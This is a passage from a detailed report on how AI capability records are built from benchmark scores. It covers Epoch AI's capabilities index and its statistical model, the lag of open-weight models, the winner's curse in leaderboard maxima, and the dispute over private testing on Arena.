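| Gap | 7.73 | 7.75 |

The gap no longer looks constant in the September table, which gives the same four models scores of 155.07, 146.47, 161.71 and 151.00. On those figures, it grew from 8.60 points to 10.71. Two dates and one version of the index are too little evidence to say whether open-weight models are falling behind. Both series should at least come from the same download, since mixing versions could create or hide a gap of this size.

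Missing labels can also change the result. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.94 on 7 April, but its accessibility column is blank. Until Kimi K2.6 arrives on 20 April, the gap is 7.79 points if GLM-5.1 is counted as open-weight and 9.51 if the filter drops it. Blank labels need checking by hand because a filter will usually treat them as "no".

The delay is often more useful than the gap in points. The full series passed 151.60 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 reached that level about five months later. Epoch AI puts the average delay from January to May 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points. It considers an open-weight model to have caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model must instead score higher than the leader, the average delay rises to six months.

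Both estimates may be too low. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

### Matching the rules to the question

A forecaster should write down the counting rules before fitting anything. The main combinations are these:

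| Forecasting question | Models to count | Date to use | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will any AI system reach this level? | All models with comparable scores, including restricted and internal ones | Earliest date on which the tested version existed | Keep the record |
| When will the public first have access to it? | Generally available models, including paid variants | General release | Keep the record |
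| What is the best model that customers can use on a given day? | Models on offer that day | Start and end of access | Remove the model |
| When will anyone be able to run it without the developer's control? | Open-weight models | Publication of the weights | Keep the record |
| What will a hub's highest score be at year-end? | Whatever the hub lists | Publication of the score | Follow the hub |

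Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* shows how detailed the rules for the last kind of question must be. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. A model doesn't have to be publicly released to count, but it needs a score on the index. The person resolving the question may include a model released in 2026 but scored after the deadline. If Epoch AI revises the index, the latest official scores apply.

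That rule on revisions can change how a question resolves. When Claude Fable 5 took first place, its ECI was 161, according to the news site ProPakistani. The September table lists it at 162.48, with the same release date of 9 June. A question about whether any model released by the end of June would score above 162 would therefore resolve "no" on the original figure and "yes" on the revised one.

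## How can a series be built when most models were never run on most benchmarks?

A series based on one benchmark leaves out every model that nobody ran on it, which for most benchmarks is most models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about seven scores per model and 19% of the 6,802 in a full table, even after dropping models with three or fewer results. The paper therefore estimates a single capability number for each model from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI uses this method for the ECI.

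### Why scores are missing

Testing costs money and takes staff time, especially for agent tasks that run for hours, so testers have to choose which models to run on which benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that its staff tend to test frontier models first, which leaves patchier coverage of smaller ones. This order suits a running maximum because small models seldom set records. But a strong model from a little-known developer may go untested for a long time. Testers also can't run a restricted model until its developer gives them access.

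Other gaps appear because benchmarks age. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually saturates in one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them. Testers then stop running it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes eight old question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on a model newer than mid-2024. Most of the models tested on them had scored around 90%. The lab's table of scores is only 6% full, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model.

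Developers also leave out weak results. Suppose a model scores 56, 53, 51, 49, 47 and 44% on six benchmarks, an average of 50%. If the developer publishes only the best four, the average rises to 52.25%, and the model looks better than it is even though every published score is accurate. Such gaps are more harmful than those caused by a lack of money, because the missing scores are probably low.

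Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To counter this, Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independently run leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are favorable to the model. This works once those results exist, but a series built from the tables that developers publish on launch day is still exposed to cherry-picking.

### What a gap does to a single-benchmark series

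A model can't raise the running maximum until somebody tests it, so a late test can change dates that seemed settled. In this example, testers don't get to the March model until August:

| Release | Score | Running maximum as seen in July | Running maximum after the August test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| March | 62, measured in August | 50 | 62 |
| May | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| July | 64 | 64 | 64 |

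In July, the data show that a level of 60 was first reached that month. After the August test, that date changes to March, and the May model loses its record. If the existing scores stay the same, further tests can make such dates earlier but not later. When scores are missing, the date in the series is therefore the latest one that fits the available scores, although a lucky score can still make it too early.

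A fair comparison between models has to account for how difficult each benchmark is. If we averaged each model's available scores, a model tested only on easy benchmarks could rank above a better one tested only on hard ones. The only evidence about difficulty is how the same models scored on several benchmarks.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Before fitting anything, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that they run from 0 for random guessing to 1 for the highest score a perfect model could get:

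rescaled score = (s − g) / (u − g)

Here g is the expected score from guessing and u is the highest attainable score, which is below 1 if some reference answers are known to be wrong. On an error-free test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

Ho and colleagues then assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

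C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. It tends to be low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because models improve on it gradually.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

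Ho and colleagues fit the curves by starting every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusting them all together by computer to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A mild penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The calculation takes seconds. It uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so any rise in capability over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption about progress.

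The curve can also be turned round to show what a score implies:

C_m − D_b = (1 / α_b) × ln( s / (1 − s) )

We can use this formula to compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as a third model was run on both of theirs. Suppose model P was run only on an easy benchmark, model Q only on a hard one, and model R on both, and that both slopes are 0.1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
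|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | not tested |
| R | 70% | 20% |
| Q | not tested | 45% |

1. On the easy benchmark, P is 17.3 points above the difficulty and R is 8.5 points above it. P is therefore 8.9 points more capable than R, after rounding.
2. On the hard benchmark, Q is 2.0 points below the difficulty and R is 13.9 points below it. Q is therefore 11.9 points more capable than R.
3. If we set R at 140, P is at 148.9 and Q is at 151.9.

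Q comes out three points ahead, even though its only score is 45% and P's is 85%. The calculation also puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 153.9 and the easy one's at 131.5.

The comparison depends heavily on R. If R had scored 26% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, that benchmark would look easier, and Q would drop to 148.5, just below P. On a test with 100 questions, those six points are only one and a half standard errors. The slopes also matter, since P would lead by 2.9 points if the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2. Real fits have to estimate the slopes too, and four scores are too few for that. Several models, preferably of different strength, need to have taken both benchmarks.

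Without a shared model, the comparison has no basis, because we could add 50 points to both Q's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted score. The computer would still return a number for Q, but the penalty on large values would determine it. This matters for Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to a page about Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website, too few results connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data for its index values to be directly comparable with the public ones.

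Even with a well-connected table, the zero and unit of the scale must still be chosen. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI rescales the same kind of scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### How well does the single scale fit?

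Ho and colleagues first checked whether the ranking looked sensible. Newer models that users regard as better, such as GPT-5, ranked above older ones such as o3. This is weak evidence, because many cruder methods would produce the same order.

They also compared the curves' predictions with the actual scores. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The curves were fitted to these same scores, so the averages don't measure how well the method would predict a missing score.

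The comparison with METR's time horizons is a stronger test because it uses a different kind of measurement. Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models with a published METR horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the remaining 40%, where the R² was 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond scores instead of the combined capability gave 0.75. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough models in common with METR's data to test this way, and their median R² was 0.62.

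A few single benchmarks did better than the combined scale. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high value is easy to get with so few points. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average would. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to give a better general measure than most single benchmarks. Repeating the test today would provide weaker evidence, because METR Time Horizons is now one of the ECI's 59 inputs.

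The fitted line implies that a model's time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability. That is about 4.5 points on the ECI's scale, close to the roughly 5 points that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

The method is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of difficulty estimates fits the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. This directly affects a running maximum, because the capability estimates of new record holders depend heavily on hard benchmarks. The paper's data end on 17 November 2025, as Ho notes in a separate post, one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

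### The Bayesian version of November 2026

The error bars in the original paper show how far a model's capability can move before the overall misfit grows by 5%. They indicate how sensitive the fit is but don't give a probability. Epoch AI published a new method on 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

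A Bayesian model begins with a prior, which sets out how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the scores. It then combines the prior with the data to produce a range of plausible values. The S-curve stays the same. These are Epoch AI's priors, on a raw scale that it later converts to ECI points:

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Every value from −50 to 50 equally likely |
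| Difficulty of each benchmark | The same range, with all difficulties adding up to zero |
| Slope of each benchmark | Positive, with a typical spread that the model learns from all benchmarks |
| Noise of each benchmark | Positive, with a typical level and spread that the model learns from all benchmarks |

Epoch AI uses a flat prior on capability, so it doesn't pull a model with few results towards the average model or its predecessor. Such a pull, called shrinkage, is one remedy for the winner's curse. Epoch AI does apply shrinkage to the slopes and noise levels, so a new benchmark with a handful of results starts with a slope typical of the others and moves away from it as more scores arrive.

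Scores scatter around the curve by an amount that differs between benchmarks. If σ_b is the standard deviation of this scatter at an expected score of 50%, then at an expected score μ it is

standard deviation = 2σ_b √( μ(1 − μ) )

Dividing σ_b by the steepness of the curve at a model's score gives the approximate uncertainty about capability from that score. With σ_b at 0.1 and a slope parameter of 0.1, a single score of 50% gives a standard error of about 4 ECI points. Four such scores reduce it to 2 points and sixteen to 1, for 90% intervals of about plus or minus 3.3 and 1.6 points. Real intervals must also include uncertainty about the benchmarks' own difficulties and slopes. A model with few results therefore stays on the chart, but with a wide interval.

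Epoch AI uses a computer to draw thousands of plausible solutions, each with a value for every model and every benchmark. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these solutions, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Anyone with the solutions can find the probability that one model is more capable than another by calculating the share in which it has the higher value. This is better than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap. If a benchmark that was run on both models is harder than it seems, both models' values move up together, so their order can be clear even when each value is uncertain.

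Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because every solution sets them at exactly 130 and 150. The other models' intervals therefore describe positions relative to those two. GPT-5's capability is still uncertain, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals.

The new version also tightens the four-result minimum by requiring at least four of a model's rescaled scores to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with rescaled scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30 has seven results but only three in that range, so it would get no ECI. The rule excludes models whose scores contain little information, but it could also delay a record if a model scores almost perfectly on the benchmarks that testers run first.

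Perfect scores are also difficult to handle because the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses to describe the scatter, can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore changes 0 to 0.001 and 1 to 0.999. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises this step. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1. Under the formulas, recording the same answers as 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would make the evidence for an expected score of 99% over one of 95% about nine times stronger.

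Values downloaded before 4 November come from a different fitting method than those downloaded after it, so the two should not go into one series. A forecaster who wants to continue an older series should download the whole history again.

### New results can change old records

In a joint fit, correcting one model's score can change the estimates of other models that nobody has retested. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose a tester finds a fault in R's run on the hard benchmark and corrects R's score from 20% to 26%. Q's estimate falls by 3.4 points and P takes the lead, although the scores of P and Q haven't changed. Threshold dates can therefore move later as well as earlier.

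The same kind of reversal has happened near the real frontier. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.03. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, they score 153.06 and 153.31, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead of almost 2 points became a deficit of 0.25. As a result, GPT-5.2's release raises the running maximum in the newer data but not in the older data.

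In the older data, Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval ran from 151.54 to 158.38, which included GPT-5.2's score, so the order of the two models was already uncertain. Epoch AI expects values to "shift slightly" as it adds results. A change of about a point in each model's score is small compared with an interval of almost 7 points, but large compared with the gap between consecutive leaders. The general level of the series is therefore more stable than the list of record holders, and claims about which company led in a given month need the most caution.

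One way to test a model's record is to redraw the series separately from each saved download. If the model sets a record in all of them, the result doesn't depend on which download was used. If it sets a record in only some, the chart should mark that record as disputed.

### Can one number stand for many skills?

The curve assumes that a model with higher capability does better on every benchmark, but real models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

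Averaging skills into one general score can hide progress in a running maximum. Suppose one model scores 160 in programming and 150 in mathematics, and a later one scores 150 and 158. If both skills count equally, the later model averages 154 against the earlier model's 155 and sets no record, even though it raises the mathematics record by 8 points. The general series would then give too late a date for when AI could do a particular kind of mathematics.

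People find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the reverse. A single scale can't reproduce this pattern, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to measure the skills separately. It scored each model, and each of nine groups of human test-takers, on four abilities. The weight on each ability varies by benchmark, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. After looking at which benchmarks grouped together, the lab named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

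With four abilities, the model predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did, by about 1,000 on the lab's measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. That is good evidence that the single scale loses real information. But the scores alone could not determine what the four abilities were, and repeated runs produced different sets. The lab had to add the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last.

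Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, while the results for frontier models stayed the same. The best models are likely above the average person in fluid intelligence in six runs and still below in the other four. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The legacy question-answering scale has a worse problem, because no frontier model has been run on the eight benchmarks that define it best. The lab left that scale out of its forecasts because recent models' positions on it came from the assumptions.

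Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test and concedes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues chose a single number mainly to see whether the simplest version would work. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. These use fewer benchmarks, so their values are less certain and they cover fewer models. They are better for questions about those fields when the leading models have enough results. For broad comparisons over several years, the general index has more data.

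A second objection concerns distances on the scale. *FAQ* suggests that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. That would change the height of each step, and therefore any trend fitted to the steps, but the same models would set records on the same dates as long as their order stayed the same.

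A high index value also does not mean that a model can do a particular job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Dangerous capabilities

Benchmark coverage is thinnest for dangerous capabilities, where forecasts need it most. Only two of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, are evidently about cybersecurity. Epoch AI takes the Cybench scores from developers' reports, which may be selective. The ECI does not include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The general index could therefore rise without any change in these skills, or stay flat while a specialised model improves greatly at them.

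The best model in the Policy Lab's WMDP data scored 81% on the chemistry questions, against 43% for human experts in the field, and 88% on the biology questions, against 61%. The lab warns that such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. A running maximum of WMDP scores could show when models came to know more facts than a specialist, but not when they became able to guide someone through laboratory work.

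Few organisations can test the strongest models for dangerous skills before release, and they don't test every model. To place a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview on a common scale, testers need its results on benchmarks that other models have also been run on. Secret tests are harder to train on, but a test that only one institute can run provides few links to other organisations' results.

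Safeguards create a different gap, where a score exists but reflects both a model's skill and its willingness to do the tasks. A model that refuses a task gets no credit for it, even if it could have completed it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark but refuses half of them, whatever their difficulty. It scores 30%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, this lowers its estimated capability by 12.5 ECI points.

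Refusals can make a running maximum stay flat while capability rises. An older model with weak safeguards keeps the record because stronger models decline to answer and so score lower. Testers can avoid this if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards off. That version should have its own entry, because its score is a better guide to what the model could do if someone stole it or got round its safeguards, while the score with safeguards on is closer to what an ordinary user can get from it. Testers should report the share of refusals for both versions.

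The strongest models also score near the maximum on some benchmarks, which makes their capability harder to estimate precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The range is wider at 95% because the curve relating score to capability is about a fifth as steep there as at 50%, so a small chance difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability.

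METR's time horizons have a similar ceiling at 16 hours. Its figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview should be entered as a lower bound. It supports the claim that a model has passed 8 hours but does not establish whether any has passed 24. Entering it as exactly 16 would flatten the series at that level, even if each new model could handle longer tasks than the last.

Harder tasks are the only lasting remedy, but they again require models that have been run on both the old and new tasks. If testers run only the newest systems on the new tasks, they can't tell how the new scores relate to the old ones. They also need to run several older models that scored in the middle of the previous range, and at least some of these must score above the floor on the new tasks.

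## How far does picking the highest score overstate the frontier?

Even with a full table of well-run tests, the winner's curse would make the running maximum too high on average. Unlucky scores don't cancel this out, because when the best model scores badly, another model's score usually becomes the maximum instead. We can calculate the bias in simple cases.

### The bias for equally able models

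Suppose k models all have the same true level μ, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard error σ. Each score is then μ + σzᵢ, where zᵢ is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score belongs to the model with the largest zᵢ, so on average

highest score − true level = c_k × σ

where c_k is the average value of the largest of k such numbers.

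For two models, we can work out c_k by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of z₁ and z₂ has mean zero, and the gap has mean 2/√π, or about 1.13, so c₂ is about 0.56. With more models, the largest zᵢ is below x only if all k of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one is. The mean of that distribution is c_k, which a computer can calculate for any k.

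If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points.

| Equally able models | c_k | Average overstatement at 90% on 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 points |

With ten such models, the top score would average about 93.3%, even though none of them has a true accuracy above 90%. The bias grows slowly once there are several models. Going from one model to two adds 1.2 points, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.7. Using four times as many questions would halve every figure in the last column.

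### A clear leader and shared questions

Few models are exactly equal, and the bias shrinks quickly when one of them is well ahead. Take two models with a true gap of d points and the same standard error σ. If u = d / (σ√2), then on average

highest score − true frontier = σ√2 × φ(u) − d × Φ(−u)

Here φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u, and Φ(−u) is the chance that the weaker model scores higher. The first term alone gives a different quantity, namely how far the winner's score exceeds the winner's own true level. With σ at 2.1 points, the results are:

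| True gap | Chance that the weaker model scores higher | Frontier overstated by | Winner's own level overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 points | 16% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 6 points | 2% | less than 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

The last two columns differ because the weaker model sometimes gets the highest score by luck. Its score is then far above its own true level but closer to the better model's true level. A forecaster who wants to know what the best available model can do needs the smaller figure, while a company about to buy the top-scoring model needs the larger one.

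The errors are also not independent, because all the models answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy ones, every score goes up together, and this doesn't help any model overtake another. Write ρ for the correlation between two models' errors. Each error then has a common part and a part specific to the model, and the specific part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). Only this part affects who wins, so the bias for equally able models becomes

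c_k × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Møllersen and Holsbø derive a correlation of 0.36 from published results on image-recognition models. At that correlation the factor is 0.8, and the overstatement for ten models falls from 3.3 points to 2.6. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 2.3.

The two researchers also simulated the combined effects in a public competition with 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) and a test set of 3,000 items. The best classifier's true accuracy is 90%.

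| Classifiers | Average top score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, with independent errors | 91.73% | 1.73 points |
| Equal, with correlated errors | 91.40% | 1.40 points |
| Spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, with independent errors | 91.30% | 1.30 points |
| Spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, with correlated errors | 91.01% | 1.01 points |

The last row is the most realistic, and its top score is still one point too high. The number of test items makes a large difference. For equal and independent classifiers, the overstatement is 2.94 points with 1,000 items and 0.96 with 10,000. The number of competitors matters less. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 reduces the overstatement from 1.73 to 1.35 points. Frontier AI has far fewer close competitors than this, but many of its benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

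### What happens over time

If the true frontier rises by one point a month, a record that is three points too high by chance can hide about three months of progress.

In Møllersen and Holsbø's example of a hidden advance, a newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.05% joins their 1,000 equal classifiers at 90%. The newcomer is significantly better than any of them by the usual scientific standard, but it has only a 10% chance of beating 91.73%, the average top score of the 1,000. The problem is milder with ten rivals. On the 198-question benchmark, a model that is truly three points better than ten equal rivals has slightly less than an even chance of setting a record, if the errors are independent.

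Chance can also create records when there is no progress. If equally able models come out one after another, the second has a one-in-two chance of scoring highest so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Ten releases produce 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 records on average, or about 2.9 including the first. The running maximum climbs by 3.3 points over those ten releases, mostly in the first few.

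A constant bias doesn't change the slope of a trend, because it raises the first and last scores equally, but it does make threshold dates too early. If the series is always 3.3 points too high and the frontier rises by 10 points a year, the series reaches any given level about four months before a model truly does.

If the bias changes over time, it changes the slope. If five models are close to the top at the start of the period and twenty at the end, the bias in the GPQA example rises from 2.5 to 4.0 points, and the chart shows about 1.5 points of progress that did not happen. This is most likely when progress slows, because models bunch together when nobody can pull ahead, so the winner's curse can hide part of a slowdown.

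Scores approaching a benchmark's ceiling have the opposite effect, because their standard error shrinks. On 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points at 50% and 2.1 at 90%, so the bias for ten equal models falls from 5.5 points to 3.3. A true rise from 50% to 90% would therefore look like a rise of about 38 points instead of 40. A fitted slope may be too steep or too shallow, depending on which effect is larger over the period.

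### How large the bias is on real leaderboards

The best evidence that real leaderboards have this problem comes from *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), which randomly split the questions in each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times. For each split, it used one half to find the top model and the other half to score that model again. After averaging over each benchmark's splits, the top model's score differed by an average of 2.38 points between the halves. Since the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, that corresponds to about 1.7 points on the full benchmarks.

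They also estimated the bias for each full benchmark by repeatedly resampling its questions. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The largest is for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks in their data, and the smallest is for WildBench, which has 988.

The bias can also be small when one model is clearly ahead, even without more questions. Two parts of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, each have 114 tasks and the same seven models. In the retail part, where five models are too close to separate, the estimated bias is 2.2 points. In the telecom part, it is 0.2 points because one model scores 98.25%, well ahead of the rest.

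In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two entries, each a model combined with a harness, tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.90 points of this score is luck. That is about half a standard error, compared with the 1.54 standard errors that the formula gives for ten equal models with independent errors. The bias is evidently much smaller here because the entries differ in ability and answer the same questions. In simulated benchmarks built to resemble SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew every model's true level, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average.

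This benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.90 points. The comparison is rough, since the estimate applies to the leaders of early 2026 and the bias may have been different when each record was set. A small increase can be genuine, but it would be unwise to treat all 13 as separate advances. All these estimates also leave out the variation that would appear if the models answered the same questions again. They measure how far a winner's score exceeds that winner's own true level, so the overstatement of the frontier is smaller.

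*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests how often the top-ranked model is really the best one. It uses data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking of downloadable models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. They propose reporting a set of plausible winners instead of a single one.

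This finding concerns which model leads and provides little information about how high the true frontier is. If the true levels of twenty models are within half a point of each other, the one in first place will seldom be the best of them, but its true level will be at most half a point below the best. A running maximum can therefore estimate the level fairly well even when the wrong model holds the record. The percentages also come from a particular kind of leaderboard, so they can't be applied directly to the handful of models at the frontier.

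Some leaderboards are more stable. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a search engine benchmark whose public document leaderboard has 5,793 queries. The top system never fell below third place in 1,000 resamples, and the researchers concluded that it was "not there by luck".

### The dispute over private testing on Arena

The contenders discussed so far are all public, but a developer can also create contenders privately by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the one with the highest score. A public dispute began in 2025 over whether this seriously distorts the ratings on Arena, the public voting site.

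For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025. They traced hidden test versions back to their developers by asking each anonymous model who had trained it. Meta had 27 of these versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had ten. The researchers argue that only a few favoured companies knew they could test hidden versions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

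They then simulated the benefit by giving a family of model versions an average rating of 1200, drawing a rating for each version, and recording the highest as the number of versions grew. The paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but its fuller account of the simulation reports about 50 points from twenty.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical method that turns Arena's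 votes into ratings. The result therefore depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. According to the note, the real effect is about a tenth of the size claimed.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from pure luck are closer than this suggests. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates a standard error of 6.3 rating points after 3,000 votes, and a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical copies of one model. But its approximation for c_k is too high for 50 copies. The exact value, 2.25, reduces the gain to about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11.

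The much larger figures come from versions that really differ in how much voters like them. In one example from the appendix, the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 gains about 56 points. With the exact c_k, the gain is 47. Luck accounts for only 9% of that, because voting noise contributes 40 of the total variance of 440. The other 43 points or so are a true difference between the chosen version and the average one. LMArena is right that this part isn't a measurement error and that the choice of 20 points determines the result, and nobody outside the companies knows the true spread among Meta's 27 versions.

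The real difference can still mislead people. A version chosen because Arena's voters like it may be no better at anything else. It also has an advantage over a rival that submitted a single version, even if the two companies' models are equally good on average. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one customers can use. LMArena says it publishes results only for publicly available models.

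The researchers also tried the method on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. That gap is about what one would expect from noise, given uncertainty ranges of roughly plus or minus 20. A developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise, so LMArena's objection that the two ranges overlap is true but doesn't rule out a gain. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B got 1097 and 1059. If the published ranges are the usual 95% ones, that gap is a little over two standard errors, so part of it is probably real. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate the typical gain.

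LMArena's strongest argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release. These votes played no part in choosing the version, so they move a lucky rating back towards its true level. If a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 should roughly halve the error. LMArena also planned to mark ratings as provisional after heavy private testing. Both help readers of the current leaderboard, but neither corrects a running maximum built from launch-day ratings, which keeps the inflated figure unless its builder downloads the later rating.

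*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the most famous case in its conference abstract, where a company tried 27 private versions before releasing one model, which came second. A model in second place doesn't raise the running maximum over all developers, however many versions its maker tried, but it could raise a series for that company alone.

When models' scores are close, their Arena rankings are fragile even without private testing. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model is in first place. The method searches for the most damaging votes to remove, so chance alone would rarely have the same effect.

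### How secure are the ECI records?

Epoch AI's table of September 2026 makes it possible to compare each record's lead with the uncertainty in its score. The 90% intervals come from fitting the index again to 500 resampled versions of the data. These are the 13 records since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering:

| Record | ECI | Lead over the previous record | 90% interval | Is the previous record's score inside the interval? |
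|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | 132.97–138.02 | No |
| o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 140.92–143.72 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | 142.62–147.29 | Yes, just |
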